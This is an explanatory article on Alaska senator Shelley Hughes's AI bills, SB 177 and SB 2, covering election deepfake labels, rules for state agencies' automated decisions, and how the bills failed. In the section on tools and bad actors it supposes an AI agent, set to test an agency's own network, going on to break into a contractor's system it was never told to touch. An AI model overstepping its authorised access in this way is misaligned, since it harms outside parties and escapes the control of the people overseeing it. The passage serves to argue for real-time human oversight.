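# Shelley Hughes on AI risk, government use of AI and election integrity

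## Shelley Hughes, the two bills and the view of AI as a tool

Shelley Hughes is a Republican politician from Palmer, Alaska, who sponsored two state Senate bills on artificial intelligence, SB 177 in 2024 and SB 2 in 2025. Neither became law. Both would have required a disclosure on political deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered recordings and images of real people. They would also have set rules for state agencies that use AI and let people who were harmed sue. Hughes deliberately left private AI development out of the bills.

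Hughes entered the Alaska House in 2013 and moved to the Senate in 2017, where she chaired the Judiciary Committee for a time and was majority leader from 2021 to 2023. She also sat on the AI task force of the National Conference of State Legislatures and mentioned that work when presenting each bill. In November 2025 she resigned her seat to run full time for governor. Seventeen tickets competed in the primary of 18 August 2026 for four places on the November ballot. Hughes and her running mate, the retired general Blake Gettys, were eighth with 8,153 votes, or 5.61 per cent, in an unofficial count a week later with all but two precincts reporting (State of Alaska, *Election Summary Report*, 2026). The four candidates in the November election were the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won, and the Republicans Bernadette Wilson, Dave Bronson and Treg Taylor (Bickerton, *Democrat wins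 Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*, 2026).

### How the bills fared

The legislature released the text of SB 177 on 12 January 2024, ahead of the session, and the Senate gave it a first reading on 16 January. The bill went first to the State Affairs Committee, a panel of five senators chaired by Scott Kawasaki, a Democrat from Fairbanks. According to the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate State Affairs Standing Committee* (2024) minutes for 1 February, Hughes presented the bill as a work in progress, meant to start a conversation, and invited amendments. Four outside witnesses spoke: Spence Purnell, then at the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank; Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which studies technology policy; Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford; and Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen. All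 four favoured some form of action but had reservations about wording and enforcement. Purnell, Castro and Persily testified again the following year, on SB 2.

The committee returned to SB 177 on 4 April and also took up its own bill to create a state task force on AI at that meeting. On 23 April it advanced an amended version of SB 177. Plural Policy's *SB 177* (2024), a log of the bill's progress, records that only two senators recommended passage, while a third made no recommendation and Kawasaki recommended further amendment. The Senate had already planned to send the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and on 24 April it added the Finance Committee after that. The session was due to end in mid-May, and the bill got through neither committee.

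The original bill's title covered "cybersecurity" and "data privacy" in general. The Alaska State Legislature's *CS for Senate Bill No. 177(STA)* (2024), the committee's rewrite, had a narrower title covering election deepfakes, the use of AI by state agencies and the transfer of personal data between them. Hughes gave the same title to SB 2, a later form of the amended bill. The legislature released SB 2 on 10 January 2025, and the Senate introduced it on 22 January.

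SB 2 had one hearing, on 29 April 2025, with three of the committee's five members present. Another senator's bill on synthetic media in elections came up the same afternoon. According to the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate State Affairs Standing Committee* (2025) minutes, Hughes told members they could remove the deepfake section from SB 2 and leave the subject to other legislation. Senator Elvi Gray-Jackson thought AI was moving too fast for a task force and offered to help lower the bill's estimated cost. Kawasaki said he would work with Hughes to speed up the bill, then held it in committee.

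The Alaska State Legislature's *Bill History/Action for Legislature* (2025) lists no hearing on SB 2 after that April afternoon, and the bill was still in State Affairs more than a year later. Hughes, its only sponsor, had left the Senate before the second year's session began. The bill lapsed in committee when the 2025–2026 legislature ended.

### What the terms mean

Hughes's definition of a deepfake is narrower than the everyday one, which covers almost any realistic fake produced by software. Under her definition, a reasonable person must believe that the material shows a real individual saying or doing something that never happened, and the material must leave a fundamentally different impression of that individual's appearance, conduct or words. Some of the clips that Hughes's office played for the committee in 2024 would probably fail this test. One put senators' faces on Star Wars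 characters, and another showed Hughes as Queen Elizabeth II. Hughes said she had kept them unconvincing on purpose so that they would not spread. The definition applies however the material was made, so a doctored photograph can qualify even if nobody used AI to make it.

The definition of AI changed between the two bills. Hughes's slides in February 2024 gave a single broad definition, covering any automated system that used data, machine learning or comparable techniques to make a decision or help a person make one. Purnell warned that this wording could arguably cover Google Search and spellcheckers. Hughes also had a budgetary reason to narrow it, because the fiscal note, the official estimate of what the bill would cost the state, covered a lot of ordinary software.

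By April 2025 the single definition had become two. In *Senate Bill 2*, the slides for that month's hearing, Hughes and Preston (2025) divided AI into generative and rules-based systems. (Eleilia Preston was Hughes's legislative aide.) A rules-based system processes information by fixed instructions and infers nothing beyond them. The year before, Hughes had compared it to an Excel spreadsheet, where someone enters data and gets a calculated result. A generative system infers from its input how to produce an output, has some autonomy, and may keep adapting after an agency starts using it.

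"Generative" is an odd label for that second category, because most people use the word for systems that write text or make pictures. The slide's wording is very close to the general definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act, whose definitions Persily had recommended to the committee in 2024. Read literally, it would cover a model that learned from data how to rank applicants for a state benefit, even if the model doesn't generate text. That breadth probably suits the purpose of the agency rules better than the label does, since a learned score can hurt an applicant as badly as a generated letter.

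Those rules centre on "consequential decisions", the bills' term for state decisions that can affect a person's legal rights, employment, finances, health or licensure. Hughes (2025) wrote in *SB 2 Artificial Intelligence Act*, the sponsor statement for the second bill, that these decisions "impact lives", and gave hiring, eligibility for services and qualification for a licence as examples.

### The tool and the bad actor

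Hughes made the same general case for both bills, often in the same words, beginning with the claim that AI has already arrived. In January 2024 the Alaska Watchman, a news site, quoted her as saying of AI, "We cannot stop it. It is already part of our daily lives", with a smartphone's map program as the example. At the first hearing she traced AI's history to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and to Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that imitated human problem-solving. The sponsor statement of February 2025 repeats the January 2024 text so closely that it still calls deepfakes in "the 2024 election cycle" inevitable, three months after the election.

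If nobody can stop AI, legislators have to decide how to live with it. Hughes wrote on the slides for both years that "A.I. is a tool and in itself is not inherently evil." In her view, the danger comes from people who misuse it, so lawmakers should "protect against bad actors and harness A.I. for good".

She had reasoned this way about drones a decade earlier. In Alaska Public Media's *Republican Shelley Hughes leans on record as legislative bridge-builder*, an interview from the 2026 campaign, Hughes recalled that when she was new to the House, people around the country wanted states to ban unmanned aircraft, and Kawasaki had a bill to do so in Alaska. She decided against a ban. "The operators could do bad things, but there's nothing evil about the equipment," she said. By her account, the legislature's support helped the University of Alaska Fairbanks win a federal drone test site, and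 a small industry followed. At the 2024 hearing, Hughes also cited the drone work as a reason to write rules that do not depend on a particular technology.

From this starting point the slides set out principles on which she thought lawmakers could agree. The list is the same in both years:

- Tell the tool apart from the actor, guarding against the people who misuse AI while supporting innovation that does good.
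- Aim for technological neutrality, so that a rule fits the conduct whatever software is behind it.
- Make human beings responsible for AI systems and have them oversee the results.
- Be open about how the systems work and where they are in use.
- Avoid injury and other harm.
- Keep sensitive personal data private and secure.
- Practise "data hygiene", roughly the upkeep of accurate and orderly data, a point that Hughes credited to the legislature's chief information officer.
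- Neither create unfair bias nor reinforce it.
- Uphold existing law and individual rights.

The map program shows that AI is in wide use, but it is weak evidence that a legislature cannot control the newer kind. Much of what such a program does is calculate routes, which is closer to Hughes's spreadsheet than to software that fakes a candidate's voice. Her own bill, SB 2, would have barred state agencies outright from several uses of AI, including emotion recognition and social scoring (rating people on their behaviour), with some exceptions for the Department of Public Safety. "We cannot stop it" makes sense as a remark about the technology as a whole, but it conflicts with that bill when applied to particular uses.

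The idea of a bad actor also explains only half of the legislation. It fits a campaign operative who fakes an opponent's speech, but not an agency that buys software to sort licence applications, whose staff may mean well and still turn away qualified people because of a biased score. The agency rules rest on the other principles, about oversight, data and bias, which apply whether or not anyone means harm. Hughes never claimed that malice was the only source of danger, but the slogan on her slides is mostly about malice.

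The slogan is harder to apply when an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, does harm that nobody asked for. Suppose a state agency uses such an agent to look for weaknesses in the agency's own network, and the agent goes on to break into a contractor's system that no one had told it to touch. No one in this example is a bad actor of the sort Hughes had in mind, and the comparison with drones helps little because a drone pilot chooses the target. Her own slides come closer to this problem when they define generative AI as having "varying levels of autonomy" and objectives that may be only implicit, but the next slide calls AI a tool.

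Human oversight and assigned responsibility apply much better here, because neither depends on a person intending harm. In the imagined case, somebody at the agency chose to run the agent and decided what it could access and which safeguards to leave on. Whoever makes such choices can have a duty to monitor the system and answer for what it does. A slide that Hughes showed in 2024 but left out in 2025 spread accountability across developer, deployer and user, which here would include both the company that built the agent and the agency that ran it. But a supervisor could prevent the break-in only by seeing the agent's actions as they happened and being able to interrupt them. SB 2 would have had agencies review their human oversight in an impact assessment every two years, which is a long interval for a system that can act on its own.

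## Election deepfakes: why Hughes asks for disclosure

Hughes proposed requiring a label on political deepfakes but otherwise keeping them legal. The case for the label starts with what AI software can do. According to minutes from the Alaska State Legislature (2024), her aide Stephen Knouse told the State Affairs Committee at the first hearing that AI tools could copy anyone's voice and make realistic pictures of almost anyone doing anything. A fake news segment about Santa Claus, which Knouse played, and the crude clips of senators showed that cost was no obstacle. Hughes said that the Santa Claus segment came from a free tool and that paid software would do better.

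Because these tools were so easy to get, Hughes thought it "inevitable" that someone would use them in the 2024 campaign. Knouse warned in slides that synthetic media "can deprive the public of the accurate information it needs" to choose between candidates. Hughes also feared that people would lose trust more broadly and have to question reality itself. She wanted a label because "People can discount untruths," as she and Preston wrote in the 2025 slides.

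Most of that argument is easy to accept, but the last step is a claim about how viewers react to labels, and the slides for both years cite no evidence for it.

### The examples

Hughes's office gave the committee slides with examples from three countries. In New Hampshire, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged people not to vote. In Turkey, a news outlet published a fake video of a party endorsing the opposition, and a presidential candidate left the race over what the slides described as a deepfake "sex tape". In Slovakia, a fake depicted party leader Michal Šimečka promising to raise the price of beer and planning to rig the election. The 2025 slides added a video, linked to a Russian disinformation campaign, that accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

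These cases show that people make such fakes and aim them at elections, though only the Turkish one has a visible political result, the candidate's withdrawal. The cases are also awkward examples for a disclosure rule. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told the committee that the New Hampshire call was illegal even without a deepfake law. The Harris video came from abroad and, as the slide describes it, accused Harris of something rather than showing her doing it. An actor who tells a false story about a candidate on camera is lying, but the video probably falls outside Hughes's definition of a deepfake.

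Ilana Beller, also of Public Citizen, gave the committee a better example in February 2025. She described a North Carolina race in which a political action committee circulated a fake video of Mark Walker, who was running against the candidate it supported (Alaska State Legislature, 2025). In the video, Walker appeared to say that he was unqualified and that the other candidate would win. A labeling law can reach a group like this because it is a domestic campaign group that candidates can find and sue.

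### What the rule required

The first version of the rule, in the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 177* (2024), required a label on a deepfake if it showed a candidate or party in a way "intended to injure the reputation" of either, "or otherwise deceive a voter". The label attributed the deepfake to AI alone. The section set no penalty and gave nobody the right to ask a court to stop the deepfake.

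Senator Bill Wielechowski, an Anchorage Democrat, objected at the first hearing that a label tied to reputational injury would leave too much to interpretation. He asked whether a plain disclaimer would be better. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, replied that courts were more likely to uphold a narrow rule, and that a label on everything AI had touched would soon become meaningless. But he also saw a legal weakness in the reputation test, because a rule that covers only damaging fakes treats speech differently according to its viewpoint. A rule for political communications in general would avoid that problem.

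The committee chose the second option, so the amended SB 177, which the Alaska State Legislature published in April 2024, has no test of intent. The Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 2* (2025) repeats that bill's deepfake section almost unchanged. The duty falls on anyone who makes an election-related communication, or hires someone to make it, and who knows or should know that it includes a deepfake about a candidate or ballot proposition. It applies only if the communication identifies the candidate or proposition, at least indirectly, and reaches people who can vote on it. The duty also covers flattering deepfakes, which fits a worry Hughes raised in 2024 about candidates who fake a better version of themselves.

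The required label is "This communication has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence or by another means." It must stay on screen throughout a video. In an audio message, someone has to read it at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than that. Removing the label is a separate violation.

Hughes told the committee in February 2024 that injunctive relief, a court order to stop the spread of a fake, was important and that SB 177 lacked it. Weissman also asked for it. Both later texts let a candidate or registered proposition group that suffers damages seek an injunction, or sue for the damages, legal fees and costs. Hughes recognized that a court order has limits, because people may have copied and shared a video before a judge acts.

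The section's financial remedy is limited. It includes no fine or punitive damages, and a deceived voter cannot sue. A candidate would have to prove a loss, and it is hard to put a figure on the harm one unlabelled clip did to a campaign.

Satire and parody are exempt from the label, as is news coverage that makes clear a deepfake's authenticity is in doubt. A third exemption, for paid broadcasters, was disputed. Under an earlier draft, stations were expected to make a good-faith effort to check for deepfakes, but the version of 23 April 2024 dropped that. Minutes from the Alaska State Legislature (2024) record Kawasaki's complaint that a station could now knowingly take money to air a fake. Knouse answered that any lawsuit would target the creator. Hughes agreed that the burden should fall on the creator and did not believe a station would want to run a known deepfake.

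SB 2 then changed the wording of this exemption, and nobody raised the change at the bill's hearing. The amended SB 177 exempted "a person who is paid to broadcast" someone else's message, while SB 2 exempts a *deepfake* that such a person broadcasts. Read literally, the whole section stops applying to a fake advertisement once a television station airs it for money, even for the campaign that made it. A campaign's lawyer would certainly argue for that reading, though a judge might reject it because Hughes plainly meant to hold the creator responsible.

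### Three cases under SB 2

SB 2 covers only fakes made or altered with a computational technique. Its definition has two tests, one about what a reasonable person would believe and the other about whether the fake gives a fundamentally different impression. When Hughes described the definition to the committee in April 2025, she joined the tests with "and". The bill uses "or", so a fake has to meet only one of them, and the difference matters in the first case.

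Suppose a candidate speaks in English, and the campaign uses AI to release the speech in Yup'ik, in the candidate's own voice and with matching lip movements. If the translation is faithful, the second test probably does not apply, because the meaning has not changed. But viewers would wrongly think the candidate had spoken Yup'ik, so the first test seems to apply. Hughes wanted the opposite result. She gave the translation of candidates' speeches as a good use of AI and said the bill should stay focused on deceptive uses. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) suggested allowing such uses where the candidate consents. SB 2 has no exception for consent, so a careful campaign would add the label, or avoid the problem by using subtitles instead.

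A photograph edited by hand in ordinary photo software to show a candidate at a meeting that never took place is a deepfake under the first test, and SB 2 requires a label if it goes out to voters. The original SB 177 was less clear, because the editing technique had to be of "similar or greater complexity" to machine learning. Its label would also have wrongly attributed the edit to AI. The later texts fixed both faults. A lookalike posing for an ordinary camera would probably still need no label.

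Kawasaki complained in 2024 that the New Hampshire call, in which a cloned voice told people not to vote, never clearly said it came from Biden, and that the Alaska bill would have neither prevented nor punished such a call. SB 2 partly addresses this, since a recognisable voice identifies a candidate indirectly. A call therefore needs a label if it uses the voice of someone on the listener's ballot. But SB 2 does not cover a call in the voice of an election official or a famous singer if the message mentions no candidate or proposition, regardless of how many people it keeps from voting. Weissman had suggested a specific provision on deepfakes that deter or mislead voters, but neither later text has one.

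### Labels that people ignore, and fakes that carry none

Kawasaki's main doubt in 2025 was that AI filters had become so common that everything would need a disclosure. Hughes answered by repeating the definition, which excludes routine editing. Spence Purnell, who had moved from the Reason Foundation to the R Street Institute, expected many campaigns to add labels just to avoid liability, which could make the labels less effective. He did not think this was a bad outcome, but he had more confidence in teaching people to judge what they see. Castro warned that other states had defined AI poorly and ended up with labels that did not work.

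SB 2 gives campaigns a reason to label too much, because an unnecessary label breaks no rule, while a missing one can lead to damages and the other side's legal fees. But few campaigns want the word "manipulated" across their own advertisement, which should limit unnecessary labels. How much a label tells voters is a separate problem. In ITIF's *Testimony to the Alaska State Legislature* (2025), Castro argued that a label should warn of deception, not of AI, and pointed to California's shorter wording, which states only that the material "has been manipulated". Neither California's wording nor SB 2's tells viewers what is false. Someone who watches a two-minute advertisement with one invented line learns that something in it is wrong, but has to guess which part.

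Castro's second objection was that foreign adversaries would ignore the law because Alaska's courts cannot reach them. He still supported disclosure, since it would hold legitimate campaigns to one set of rules. But SB 2's disclosure duty applies only to people who make or commission a fake, so even an Alaskan who knowingly reposts an unlabelled fake from abroad breaks no rule. The law could even make unlabelled foreign fakes more convincing if voters come to expect fakes to carry labels.

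Persily, by contrast, said in 2025 that people were getting better at spotting falsehoods but worse at recognising the truth, and that this distrust could harm democracy more than the deepfakes themselves. He also said that repeated warnings about online content could teach people to believe nothing. This is a serious problem for Hughes, whose argument started from the danger of lost trust. A label can help voters reject a fake, but it doesn't help them believe a genuine recording that embarrasses a candidate. Weissman had warned in 2024 that candidates would dismiss such recordings as fake.

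Persily nevertheless regarded disclosure as a modest and worthwhile first step, partly because the alternatives looked legally weaker. He told the committee that a blanket ban on AI in political communications would violate the First Amendment, while the Supreme Court had upheld disclaimer rules in *Citizens United*, the 2010 case that struck down limits on corporate campaign spending. Beller recommended labels over bans for the same reason. The precedent helps but doesn't match Hughes's proposal exactly. The disclaimers in that case told viewers who was behind an advertisement, whereas her label makes speakers discredit their own message, which a court could see as a heavier burden.

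### The case after the 2024 election

Hughes's February 2024 slide explained the urgency with the line "It's 2024! Elections are around the corner." In April 2025 the corresponding line was "No time to waste. Elections occur every year." Her evidence had also changed. According to minutes from the Alaska State Legislature (2025), Hughes told the committee that deepfakes had disrupted elections abroad in 2024, but that US research found they had spread misinformation without changing outcomes. She also said that 52 per cent of Americans struggled to tell fact from fiction in election news, and that between 25 and 50 per cent of deepfakes aimed to mislead. She thought growing awareness had helped people spot fakes, but that disclosure and penalties remained important.

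Neither the minutes nor the slides name a study behind these figures. Persily testified the same afternoon that evidence from recent elections showed little actual use of deepfakes to sway voters, which supports the first figure. Kawasaki thought the second, 52 per cent, was low. That figure supports the bill less than it might seem to, because it concerns election news in general. Much of what confuses people is slanted or wrong, and a deepfake label would not apply to it. The third figure, that at least half of deepfakes do not aim to mislead, would if correct give some support to the test of intent that the committee had removed.

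Deepfakes appeared in 2024, as Hughes had predicted, but by her own account they did not decide anything in the United States. That weakens the case for urgency but doesn't refute the case for a label, because Hughes's complaint was that fakes deprive voters of accurate information, which can happen without changing who wins. National results are also weak evidence about a state legislative race that a few dozen votes might settle. And they reflect the tools of 2024, which Beller had already warned were improving quickly and becoming easier to get.

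### What became of SB 33 and SB 64

Hughes had offered to leave deepfakes to other bills. One was Senator Mike Cronk's SB 33, which would have prohibited knowingly using synthetic media in campaign material unless a label disclosed the manipulation. It would also have treated a deepfake that defames someone as defamation "per se", so the victim would not have to prove harm. But Persily pointed out that public figures who sue for libel must prove actual malice.

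The other was SB 64, a large elections bill that Wielechowski led. The Alaska State Legislature's sponsor statement for it has the heading "Banning Deepfakes", but the version that the Senate amended in May 2025 allowed them with a label. This text, the Alaska State Legislature's *CS for Senate Bill No. 64(FIN) am* (2025), differs from SB 2 in ways that change all three of the cases above:

- The translated speech would probably need no label, because both parts of the definition had to apply and the meaning had not changed.
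- The hand-edited photograph would escape, since the rule covered only manipulation by AI.
- The cloned voice would probably escape too. The rule was limited to messages that could only be an appeal to vote for or against a specific candidate, and "don't vote" is not obviously one.

SB 64 was stronger than SB 2 on sharing because it let anyone harmed by a fake sue a person who spread it knowing it was fake, although internet services and broadcasters were exempt. Replacing Hughes's section with this one would therefore have fixed the reposting gap but created two others.

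In the end Alaska got neither. The House Finance Committee's draft of 28 January 2026, the Alaska State Legislature's *House CS for CS for Senate Bill No. 64(FIN)* (2026), no longer mentioned synthetic media in its title, and neither did the final bill, the Alaska State Legislature's *Enrolled SB 64* (2026). Since the Alaska constitution requires a bill's title to express its subject, the deepfake rule had almost certainly been removed before the bill reached the governor.

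Governor Mike Dunleavy then vetoed the rest, citing legal and operational problems in a 30 April announcement (Office of the Governor of Alaska, *Governor Vetoes Senate Bill 64 Due to its Numerous Legal, Operational Concerns*, 2026). On 4 May the legislature tried to override the veto but fell two votes short of the 40 it needed, voting 38 to 22 (Brooks, 2026). SB 33 does not appear to have become law either, since the legislature passed two election-related bills in the 2026 session and Dunleavy vetoed both (Ballotpedia, 2026).

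Wielechowski intends to try again under the new governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who takes office on 7 December 2026. Hutzler (2026), in *Alaska’s new Democratic governor reignites push for election improvements outgoing Republican vetoed*, quotes him as "100%" committed to helping bring a new version to the legislature. The priorities Hutzler describes mostly concern absentee ballots, such as letting voters correct mistakes and ending the witness-signature requirement.

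## Automated decisions by state agencies: what Hughes would require

The longer half of SB 2 sets rules for state agencies that use AI to help make decisions about residents. Hughes noted in the sponsor statement that agencies have a "vast amount of data" and may put it into software that produces decisions. People can lose a job, a service or a licence because of those decisions, so Hughes thought they should know when an agency uses AI on them and have some recourse if it harms them.

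Hughes was open to government use of AI. According to Alaska State Legislature minutes, she told the committee in April 2025 that it could ease staffing and budget problems by speeding up routine work. But residents have little choice about dealing with the state, whereas they can often leave a company whose software they distrust for a competitor. A nurse who wants to work in Alaska, for example, has to satisfy the state's licensing board.

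### A refused licence, step by step

Suppose such a nurse has just moved to Alaska. The board uses software that has learned from old files which applications look suspicious. The software treats a two-year gap in the nurse's work history as a sign of hidden disciplinary trouble, when the nurse was actually caring for a parent. The board follows the software's advice and refuses the licence. The software counts as generative AI under SB 2 because it infers its answer from data, and a licensing decision is consequential.

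The nurse could have learned about the software before applying. The Alaska State Legislature's text of SB 2 requires the Department of Administration to inventory, every two years, all generative systems that agencies use for consequential decisions, and to publish the inventory on its website. Each entry gives the system's name, its vendor, what it does, whether the agency assessed it before use, and the date of the latest assessment. A system that the board bought just after one inventory might not appear for almost two years.

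The entry draws on an impact assessment, which the head of the agency must carry out at least every two years. Regulations would also require one before a system goes into use. The assessment must examine how well the system works, who oversees it, who answers for it, how people can appeal, and what policies govern its use. It must also weigh the benefits and risks to the state, including cybersecurity, against a separate account of the effects on people's liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy, and look for unlawful discrimination. In the nurse's case, a good assessment would check how many applicants with gaps in their work history had hidden something, and whether the software turned away more women because women more often leave work to care for relatives.

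The agency would assess its own systems, though, because SB 2 requires no outside auditor. The bill also sets no error rate at which an agency must stop using a system. The agency head only has to consult the commissioner of administration about the system's future. The public would not see the assessment, because the committee dropped the publication requirement in April 2024, although *SB 2 An Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence Sectional Analysis* (Hughes, 2025) still lists publication among the bill's requirements.

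The board must also notify everyone whom the system may "legally or significantly" affect, but SB 2 does not say when or in what detail, so one line on the application form might be enough. Hughes's 2024 slides called for AI that was "explainable", but neither bill gives a person the right to an explanation of a particular decision. The nurse might therefore know that the board used AI but not that the gap was the problem.

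The board also needs consent before it asks for or acquires sensitive personal data for the system. This category covers race and ethnicity, political and religious views, genetic and biometric data, location, financial records, and identifiers such as a Social Security number. It does not include work history, so the board could use the fact that sank the application without asking. Medical records are missing too, apart from genetic data, even though health is one of the five subjects that make a decision consequential. (Job applicants get a separate protection: an agency must obtain their consent before it uses generative AI in a video interview.)

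SB 2 does not specify what happens to people who refuse. Unless the board has to process their applications by hand, those applications could stall, which would make consent a formality. The duty also applies only when an agency solicits or acquires data, so it may not cover records the agency already had. That gap is serious because the bill's sponsor started from the amount of data that agencies already hold.

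After the refusal, the nurse can appeal and have a person review the case manually. This is probably the most useful step, because a person can hear about the sick parent, unlike software that only reads the file. But SB 2 sets no deadline for the review and does not stop the reviewer from relying on the software's original advice. Some decisions can already be appealed. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Appeals* page explains that people refused the dividend, Alaska's yearly payment to residents, can appeal if the division got the facts or the law wrong. SB 2 would also guarantee them a human reviewer.

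The last step is a lawsuit in the superior court, which Spence Purnell called an essential part of the first bill. The nurse could seek damages, punitive damages and full reasonable legal fees from the board, but only for harm caused by a breach of the bill's rules, or by gross negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct. If the board never set up an appeals process and the nurse lost six months' pay, the claim looks strong. If the board followed every rule and the software was wrong, SB 2 gives the nurse no claim for the lost pay, even after a successful appeal. Hughes said in April 2024 that the litigation provisions needed more work, a task suited to the Judiciary Committee. Neither bill got a hearing there.

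### What agencies could not do at all

SB 2 bars agencies from making consequential decisions with AI systems that involve any of the following:

- Biometric identification, which means picking out an individual by physical or behavioural traits, as facial recognition does.
- Emotion recognition from a person's face, voice or body.
- Cognitive behavioural manipulation, which the bill limits to subliminal techniques.
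- Social scoring, or rating a person's trustworthiness or social standing by behaviour or by economic, political or religious status.
- Data hosted in a country that the state has designated a foreign adversary.

The definition of social scoring covers much more than a government grading its citizens' loyalty, which is what most people would think of. Software that assesses an applicant's honesty from past conduct also rates "trustworthiness" based on "behavior", so the nurse's lawyer could argue that the board's software was illegal from the start. The same argument could be made against many of the fraud scores that benefit agencies use to decide which claims to investigate. If Hughes did not intend that, the definition needed an exception for evidence that bears directly on the decision.

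The rule on foreign data has the opposite weakness. It depends on where the data is, so an agency could use a Chinese model that ran on a server in Oregon. The original SB 177 named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The committee removed the list and let the Department of Administration designate countries by regulation. In 2025 Hughes suggested citing the US Code instead, so that Alaska would not have to update its own definition.

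The Department of Public Safety, which includes the state troopers, would be exempt for systems it uses to investigate crimes, find missing people or handle other emergencies. Fraud investigators in other departments would not be exempt. The department could use facial recognition for these purposes without an impact assessment, notice, consent or an appeals process, and the published inventory would leave out what such a system does. The department would still have to obey the bans on emotion recognition, manipulation and social scoring, and anyone harmed by its gross negligence could still sue.

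The drafting may have accidentally exempted the Department of Public Safety from one ban. The rule on foreign data applies to the department's investigations, but the regulations that would define which countries count as adversaries do not. A court might well read the two provisions together and enforce the ban anyway, though the department could use the text to argue against it.

### Data that departments already share

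The original SB 177 would have barred a state agency from sharing a person's data with another agency without the person's consent, unless a law required it. According to Alaska State Legislature minutes from February 2024, Hughes told the committee that 42 applications on myAlaska, the state's online portal for services, were shared across numerous departments, a figure she got from the legislature's chief information officer. She said the section would need refining.

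In April the committee replaced consent with notice. Notice is easier to run, since one message when a resident opens an account might cover many later transfers, but the resident can't refuse. If the nurse's board got employment records from the labour department, somebody would only have to tell the nurse. The board would still need consent to acquire sensitive data for its software, even from another department, because that duty covers data "from or about" a person.

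The slides shown to senators at SB 2's hearing in April 2025 did not reflect this change, and they described stronger privacy protection than the bill contained. They still included requirements for agencies to get consent before sharing sensitive data with each other and for outside vendors to use multi-factor authentication. By then, the bill required only notice before sharing, and a set of federal security controls had replaced the authentication rule.

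In ITIF's testimony, Daniel Castro urged lawmakers to lower barriers to data sharing where it serves the public, and to protect people by other means, such as removing names from the data. Removing names works for research or planning, but not for a licence decision, where the board has to know whose record it is reading.

### From all AI to generative AI

As introduced, SB 177 covered every kind of AI that agencies used for consequential decisions, and it let people sue individual state employees as well as the state. On 4 April 2024 the committee inserted the word "generative" into the duties on inventories, assessments, notice, consent and appeals. On 23 April it removed the right to sue employees. A year later, ITIF was still warning that personal liability would discourage technologists from working for the state, although the bill no longer included it.

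The second round also redefined a consequential decision. The original definition was a decision that "can have a legal or significant effect on an individual". The new one lists five subjects, from legal rights to licensure. Lawyers would find the list easier to apply, but it may also cover some decisions that the old test did not. For example, a system whose decision costs someone ten dollars would go in the inventory, because the decision affects their finances. The rules on notice and appeals still use the old test, so they protect only people whom a system legally or significantly affects.

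The move to generative AI made the largest difference. Hughes wanted it partly to cut the cost. In April, Kawasaki asked whether the new draft exempted rules-based systems. Alaska State Legislature minutes paraphrase Hughes as answering that such systems, which she again likened to a spreadsheet, had been in use for some time and had raised no significant concerns about harm to individuals. She added that the committee could reconsider.

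SB 2 kept the same division. Rules-based systems escape the duties that a resident would notice most, but they do not escape the whole bill:

| Rule in SB 2 | Generative AI | Rules-based AI | Public Safety investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inventory | Yes | No | Yes, without a public description |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Notice, consent and appeal | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on biometric identification | Yes | Yes | No |
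| Bans on emotion recognition, manipulation and social scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on data hosted by adversaries | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Security controls for vendors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawsuits for gross negligence or worse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hughes was wrong about the history. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent claims. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. If they differed, it sent the claimants questions, often through an online account they no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to reply as fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed about 22,000 cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in about 93 per cent of them. In 2022, in *Bauserman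 v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, which agreed to pay $20 million.

As far as its workings are known, MiDAS followed instructions that people had written, so it would count as rules-based under SB 2. If Alaska used a copy, the bill would not require an inventory entry, impact assessment, notice or human reviewer. People harmed by the system could sue only if they proved at least gross negligence, unless a court accepted that an accusation of fraud was a form of social scoring. The missing assessment matters most because testing the system's accuracy before launch could have spared Michigan's claimants the accusation. They had a right to appeal, but many learned of the accusation too late to use it.

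Castro advised writing rules for any automated decision by an agency, whether made by AI, by software with fixed rules or by a clerk who follows a procedure without discretion. This approach fits the Michigan case much better than Hughes's distinction does. Castro also warned that special burdens on AI would push agencies towards other tools, even if those tools were worse. Under SB 2, a department could avoid most of the paperwork by buying a system like MiDAS.

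The spreadsheet comparison does not justify the exclusion either, because SB 2's duties apply only to consequential decisions, which already leaves out a spreadsheet that tracks office supplies. The word "generative" excludes software that makes decisions about people, such as a program that calculates a benefit. Covering all of that software again would raise the cost. A narrower fix would be to cover any system, generative or not, that can refuse or penalise somebody before a person has looked at the case.

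### How Alaska's agencies use AI

Nearly three months before SB 2's hearing, the state's chief information officer, Bill Smith, told the State Affairs Committee how agencies were using AI. According to Alaska State Legislature minutes, agencies used it to watch network traffic for unusual behaviour. Smith's office was about to test assistants that summarise emails and draft messages, and it had built a chatbot that answered employees' questions about security policy. The Division of Motor Vehicles had an early chatbot for the public on its website. Another test chatbot had drawn on an old document and named someone who no longer held the job, so staff had to adjust it to prefer newer documents.

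None of these tools decided anything about a resident, so SB 2's first inventory might have been nearly empty. Several departments were working with vendors on other AI projects, but Smith had seen no large request for a custom-built model. The state also had some rules in place, including a guidance memo on data and AI and an AI addendum to the security plans that departments complete (Smith, 2025, *Presentation to Senate State Affairs Committee*).

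When Kawasaki asked about bias, Smith replied that the state had no specific policy on it, mainly because agencies mostly used ready-made models that had already been vetted, which lowered the risk. But general vetting can't show how a model would treat applicants for an Alaskan nursing licence. SB 2 would have required an agency to examine that question once it used the model for such decisions.

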